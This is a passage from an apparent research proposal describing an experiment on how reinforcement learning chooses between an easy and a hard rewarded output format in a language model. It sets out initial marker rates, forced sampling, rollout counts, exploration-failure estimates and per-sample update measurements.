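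The model would first learn all three formats from equal numbers of supervised examples. The experimenter would then force each marker in turn and sample 1,000 continuations to check whether the model completes both rewarded formats equally well. Next, the experimenter would set the initial rates by adding a constant to each marker's score, without changing the rest of the model. Something like this should be feasible, because Wang and colleagues edited a model's weights to make one opening more likely and got about the same accuracy as when they forced that opening.

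There would be three starting points:

| Start | Easy format | Hard format |
|---|---|---|
| Easy format common | 20% | 0.2% |
| Equal | 2% | 2% |
| Hard format common | 0.2% | 20% |

Each start would have ten runs with ordinary sampling and ten with forced sampling, for 60 runs in all. Each group would have 64 rollouts. With forced sampling, 16 would open with the easy marker, 16 with the hard marker and 32 with the unrewarded one. The loss would have no KL penalty and would not be divided by length or by the standard deviation. If chance alone decided the runs that start from equal rates, the easy format would win at least nine out of ten only about 1% of the time.

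The study should record the time to the hard format's first success separately from the time until either format makes up half of all outputs. If the hard format initially succeeds in 0.2% of rollouts and that rate stays the same, 5,000 rollouts, or about ten steps of 512, would produce ten successes on average, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000. So if the hard format succeeds within the first few steps and still loses, failed exploration doesn't explain the loss. At 0.002%, ten expected successes would need 500,000 rollouts, and the easy format could take over before the hard format has its first success. A few extra runs at that rate would show what a real failure of exploration looks like.

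To measure the effect of each sample, the experimenter would take 200 rewarded outputs in each format from the model with equal initial rates. Each output would produce one small update to a fresh copy of the model, with the advantage set to 1. The experimenter would record the size of the gradient and how much the update changed the scores of all three markers on other prompts. Repeating this with outputs in the unrewarded format, and again every 50 steps, would supply all the values of K in

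d/dt (z_easy − z_hard) = Σ_j (K_easy,j − K_hard,j) p_j A_j

where j runs over all three formats. Everything on the right-hand side is then a measured quantity, so the equation predicts how the odds should change in every run.

With forced sampling, the frequency hypothesis predicts that the odds between the two rewarded formats stay where they started. If the odds move towards the easy format by about as much as the equation predicts, the easy format's updates are stronger. Only a clearly larger shift in most runs would be evidence of a residual preference, meaning that something other than frequency or update strength favours the easy format.

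A single marker word separates the two routes unusually sharply. In ordinary text, two routes may share their first sentences and diverge gradually, so a success on one also reinforces part of the other. A second version of the study could use openings the model already produces, such as "Okay" and "Answer", but this would give less control over accuracy and length.
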